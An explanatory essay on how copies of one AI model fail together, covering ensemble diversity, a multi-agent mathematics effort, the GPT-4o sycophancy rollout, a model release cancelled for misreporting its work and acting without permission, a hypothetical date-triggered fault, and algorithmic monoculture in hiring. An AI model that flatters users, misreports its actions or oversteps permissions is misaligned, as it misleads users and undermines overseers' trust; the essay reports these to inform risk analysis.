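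AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4-based judge, which may be biased, but Li and colleagues got similar results on questions with known answers. In tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics, six samples from the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixtures they tried. This comparison favoured the repeated model because it assumed someone already knew the best model for each subject. When the test combined all three subjects and one model had to supply every answer, the two best mixtures beat it by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

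Higher average accuracy and greater diversity both went with better results across more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, but accuracy mattered more. In another test, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one model and then added answers from a second. The score rose by around 2% when the second model was about as accurate as the first, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% worse.

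These were mostly small models from 2024. The combining model also read the answers instead of counting them, so the method was partly a vote and partly a search, and it could sometimes pick out a good answer that only one sample had given. The results still give a practical reason to resample the best model unless another is nearly as good.

### Which differences help?

Nogueira and colleagues compared several ways to vary the programs in a group. They changed the model, the programming language, or the prompt, using a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The table shows the improvement a group of five achieved as a share of what it would have achieved if its programs were independent.

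| What the group shares or varies | Shared by all five programs | Varied within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model made by far the most difference, while changing the prompt made almost none, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional approach. This fits the earlier results on metaphors, where a poet persona did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. A role or persona may change how copies write, and even which options they choose in a game, without giving them different blind spots.

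In absolute terms, though, groups of five programs by one model were more reliable than mixed groups. They were fully correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for groups with different models. This is probably because stronger models wrote more programs that passed the entry tests, and so supplied more of the single-model groups. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the gain from variety can be smaller than the loss from using weaker models.

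The evidence on tools is less clear. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 65% of pairs of failing programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. But different systems usually used different models too, so this small difference may have nothing to do with the tools.

### Dividing the work among 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that the equations for fluid motion can break down even if the motion starts smoothly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on it, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI.

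According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company put the agents into groups of different sizes, and agents could communicate only within their own group. The official problem has four versions, labelled A to D. Solving A or B would show that the fluid's motion stays smooth, and solving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the agents could not all follow a shared hunch about the answer. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

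Assigning different tasks can greatly reduce the number of copies needed. Suppose that the right approach occurs to only one copy in a thousand. A hundred copies then have less than a 10% chance of finding it, and it takes about 1,050 to reach 65%. If a different instruction makes the approach occur to one copy in ten, ten copies are enough to reach 65%. An instruction like this has a much larger effect than the prompts that Nogueira and colleagues varied, because it changes the problem a copy works on, not just how the copy solves it. However, someone must first divide the problem so that the right approach falls within one group's task.

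OpenAI passed results between the groups. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity after about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received one of these prompts. Sharing results early might have drawn every group towards the same idea, but with no sharing, each group would have had to rediscover what others already knew. OpenAI has not reported a run without separate groups or without sharing, so how much each contributed is unknown.

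The agents reached the proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Lean checks each step by fixed logical rules, so it would reject an invalid step even if all 10,000 agents had found it convincing. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so that still has to be checked separately.

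## What happens when one model serves everybody?

Most copies of a commercial model work separately, each serving a different person. They don't vote or share a task, and nobody compares their answers. Correlated errors still matter because they determine how many people get a bad answer at the same time.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose a fault causes a bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and a model's copies handle a million requests a day. If the failures are independent, the copies will produce about 100 bad answers a day, give or take 10.

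Now suppose that one trigger causes all the failures. It occurs on one day in 10,000, and every answer that day fails. The average is still 100 failures a day.

| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average bad answers per day | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10,000 |
| Typical day | About 100 | 0 |
| Worst day in 10,000 | About 140 | 1,000,000 |

Real faults usually lie between these extremes. By the formula for correlated votes, an error correlation of only 0.0001 among a million answers raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. Comparing a few copies would not reveal a correlation this small.

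A test that reports only an average failure rate can't distinguish the two columns. It may also miss the shared trigger. If a company tests a million requests on one day, the independent fault will show up about 100 times, but the shared one has a 99.99% chance of not showing up. Adding more requests on the same day doesn't help, because they all meet the same conditions. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger, the company would have to test on about 30,000 different days, which would take 82 years. A tester who can guess the trigger, such as a particular date, can create it deliberately.

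If every bad answer did the same harm, the two faults would be equally bad on average. The shared fault is worse if people can correct 100 mistakes a day but not a million. However, someone will probably notice a million failures within hours, while 100 scattered failures a day could continue unnoticed for years.

### The GPT-4o update

A company can cause a shared failure by changing the model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it shouldn't. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

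OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the update's training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

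Changing how training signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. Every copy of the model gets the parameters this training produces.

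OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to some users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for models discourage it. The company released the update anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

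A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the fault was not rare. The copies that the testers tried were probably already sycophantic, but this improved the model's results on the main measurements. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the same kind of rating had helped to cause the problem.

Fortune (2025) reports another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and found wording that could have encouraged flattery. His evidence was a comparison with the prompt used after the rollback. That comparison can't establish whether the wording contributed to the flattery, because OpenAI had changed the prompt as part of the repair.

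By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes.

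### Two later cases

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it did not always tell users honestly what it had done, carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The cancellation is some evidence that the promises of 2025 had an effect, though one success does not show how often such checks fail.

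The other case was harmless but harder to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Few users would notice such a change in a rare word, but OpenAI found it by counting words across many conversations, at the suggestion of a safety researcher who had seen a few examples. The rise did not seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the words were especially common among users who had chosen an optional personality called "Nerdy". A harmful habit could spread in the same way if nobody thought to check for it.

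### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

These cases involve a fault in the shared model, but a shared algorithm can also do harm when it works normally and is better than whatever it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field contains the same plant.

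In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or one from an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest candidate left on its list. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.50 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm. A recruiter then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

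| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, they get 1.236 each instead of 1.241 with their own recruiters. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between twins, though the loss here is less than 0.5 per cent.

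The loss arises because the second firm has to take the next person on the same list. If the list ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. A second recruiter provides a new opinion, and with two recruiters both firms miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time. They would miss that candidate 14.3% of the time if they shared one recruiter's list, and they miss them 12.7% of the time when they share the slightly better algorithm's list.

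Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose to use and that would leave them worse off. A much more accurate algorithm would still benefit them. In the example, putting the best candidate first 61% of the time would be enough.

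The conditions always hold for rankings that follow the Mallows model, like those in the example, but not for every kind of error. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, it makes no difference whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones that are equally accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by using the same ranking as the first.

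The losses in their examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value by about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. If no firm can gain by changing its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best choice of sources. This assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, given where it ranks the others.

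To see why, consider the people the firms would hire under the best choice of sources. Under the present choice, earlier firms would already have hired some of them. If those people make up at least half of the group's total value, the present choice is worth at least half as much as the best one. Otherwise, more than half of the value is in people who would still be available, and firms that switched to their best sources would get at least that much on average. Since no firm can do better by switching, the firms must already be getting at least as much.

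### Rejection by every employer

The totals in these models say nothing about who gets hired. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured whether the same people fail everywhere, using the ratio

(observed share who fail everywhere) / (share expected if failures were independent)

If four employers each reject half of all applicants independently, one applicant in 16 will be rejected by all four. If all four use the same algorithm, half will be, which is eight times the rate expected from independent decisions. In tests on public datasets, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Building on the same general-purpose model did not always raise it, and the result depended on how developers adapted the model to each task.

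*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics, which had applicants play short online games and then recommended some of the applicants. Its algorithms usually differed between positions, but they used many of the same game results. Applicants could not replay the games for 330 days.

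On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the employers were then unlikely to consider them. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would be about 3%. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others. But when the study used each position's own rate, it still found more people without a recommendation than independent decisions would produce, for every number of applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

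We can't tell from the excess alone how much the shared supplier contributed to it. Some applicants may be weaker than others, and independent employers would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment were close to what chance predicts, but the researchers had deliberately made the applications about equally attractive, which removed the differences in quality that might explain part of the excess at pymetrics.

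Few people, if any, seem to have been unacceptable to every algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant had to apply to 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Averages also hid differences between racial groups. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

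Language models may bring similar problems. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that their correlated biases lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. Among the earlier audits it cites, some found discrimination against women and others found the reverse, so an employer can't assume that a bias found in one model will be the same in another.

### Does sharing an algorithm leave more people without jobs?

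Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that it usually doesn't. Raghavan also co-wrote the theorem about the two firms. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate whom one firm turns down may be next on the list when another chooses.

Different algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, and each firm hires its first choice, A and C get jobs and B does not, though neither firm ranked B last. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they will again hire A and C. If the firms shared a ranking, reversing it would change who missed out.

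This argument and the pymetrics results are about different outcomes. Hedden and Raghavan count people who end up without a job, and the number of jobs is fixed. The pymetrics software decided who would get further consideration, and it could turn down any number of people. Sharing an algorithm can therefore reduce the number of people considered by at least one recruiter without changing the number who find work. How much this matters depends on how much people who don't get the job benefit from being considered. Hedden and Raghavan think they often benefit little.

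Their argument also depends on competition for a limited number of places. A chatbot's advice isn't limited in this way, so GPT-4o can flatter one user and still flatter all the others.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system may stop exploring too early. Suppose people choose between two options and always take the one with the better record. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone who shares that record may abandon it. Separate groups with their own records are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan proved that separate groups identify the better option more often over a long enough time. They add that real platforms often experiment on purpose, and that users who ignore recommendations also supply new information.

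### When traders use the same model

In financial markets, agreement among funds can move prices. Suppose 100 funds each decide to sell on one day in 100. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more will sell on any given day is less than one in a million. If they all follow one model, all 100 sell together on one day in 100. The fall in price could then lead the model to recommend selling again, creating a feedback loop.

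Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was among those who had raised such concerns. In an earlier example from lending, converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed", according to the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote. Using models from different companies may offer little protection, since three such models made nearly the same errors in the trading test described earlier.

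### Advantages of uniform behaviour

Uniformity makes a system easier to study. Bommasani and colleagues could find out how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 algorithms because the same input always gave the same result. Nobody could repeat that experiment with 495 human recruiters, who might change their minds or remember an applicant. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when a single ranking determines the outcome than when many rankings interact.

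Testers can also learn about the other copies by testing one, to the extent that the copies share weights, software and context. If 1,000 companies each used a different model, someone would have to test all 1,000 to get the same assurance. A shared model can also treat similar people similarly, whereas a job applicant's result may depend on which human recruiter reads the application. This consistency is a benefit only if the shared rule is good, since a bad rule also applies to everyone.

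A repair reaches every copy of a model as quickly as a fault does. OpenAI used a new system prompt to give GPT-4o's copies the same correction within days of the faulty update. But that update was also meant as an improvement, so being able to change every copy at once is useful only with good checks on the changes.

A shared system can combine several opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose value the firms could only estimate. A shared ranking based on one estimate per candidate gave the worst results. Separate rankings did better, and a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. But someone still has to produce the separate estimates, and firms may stop paying for them once they can use a shared system.

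### Limiting shared failures

A staged release gives an update to a small share of users first. If OpenAI had given the GPT-4o update to 1% of ChatGPT's users, the update would have reached at most about 5 million people a week instead of up to 500 million. If a fault affects each user independently with probability 1 in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance of producing at least one case.

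The same episode shows the limits of this measure. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, and their reactions encouraged it to go ahead. A small trial helps only if someone measures the right thing and is willing to stop the release. It also can't catch a fault whose trigger hasn't occurred yet. An update with a fault triggered by a future date, for example, could pass every stage and then fail for everyone at once. For such faults, it matters more how quickly the company can return to an earlier version and whether that version has the same fault.

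Using several suppliers makes a total failure less likely. Suppose that two models each serve half of the million daily requests, and that each fails completely on one day in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on only one day in 100 million. But half the requests fail on about two days in 10,000, twice as often as one model serving everybody would fail completely, and the average is still 100 bad answers a day. The benefit is also smaller if the suppliers' models tend to fail together, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

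Hedden and Raghavan cite a proposal by two critics of monoculture, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a sector. Creel has also proposed that each firm add some randomness when it screens applications. This would give more people a chance of being considered, but firms would treat similar applicants differently.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators monitor how many employers rely on the same algorithms and how often the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Counting the companies that supply the algorithms is not enough, because one company's algorithms may differ widely and two companies' algorithms may reject the same people. Regulators would need to follow individuals across employers, but the annual reports that American employers file give only totals.

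Auditors would also have to look at each position separately. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires audits of hiring algorithms, but the city's official guidance appears to let a supplier merge data from many employers, which can hide the differences found at pymetrics. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give independent researchers access to their data. Pymetrics gave access voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other companies from doing so.
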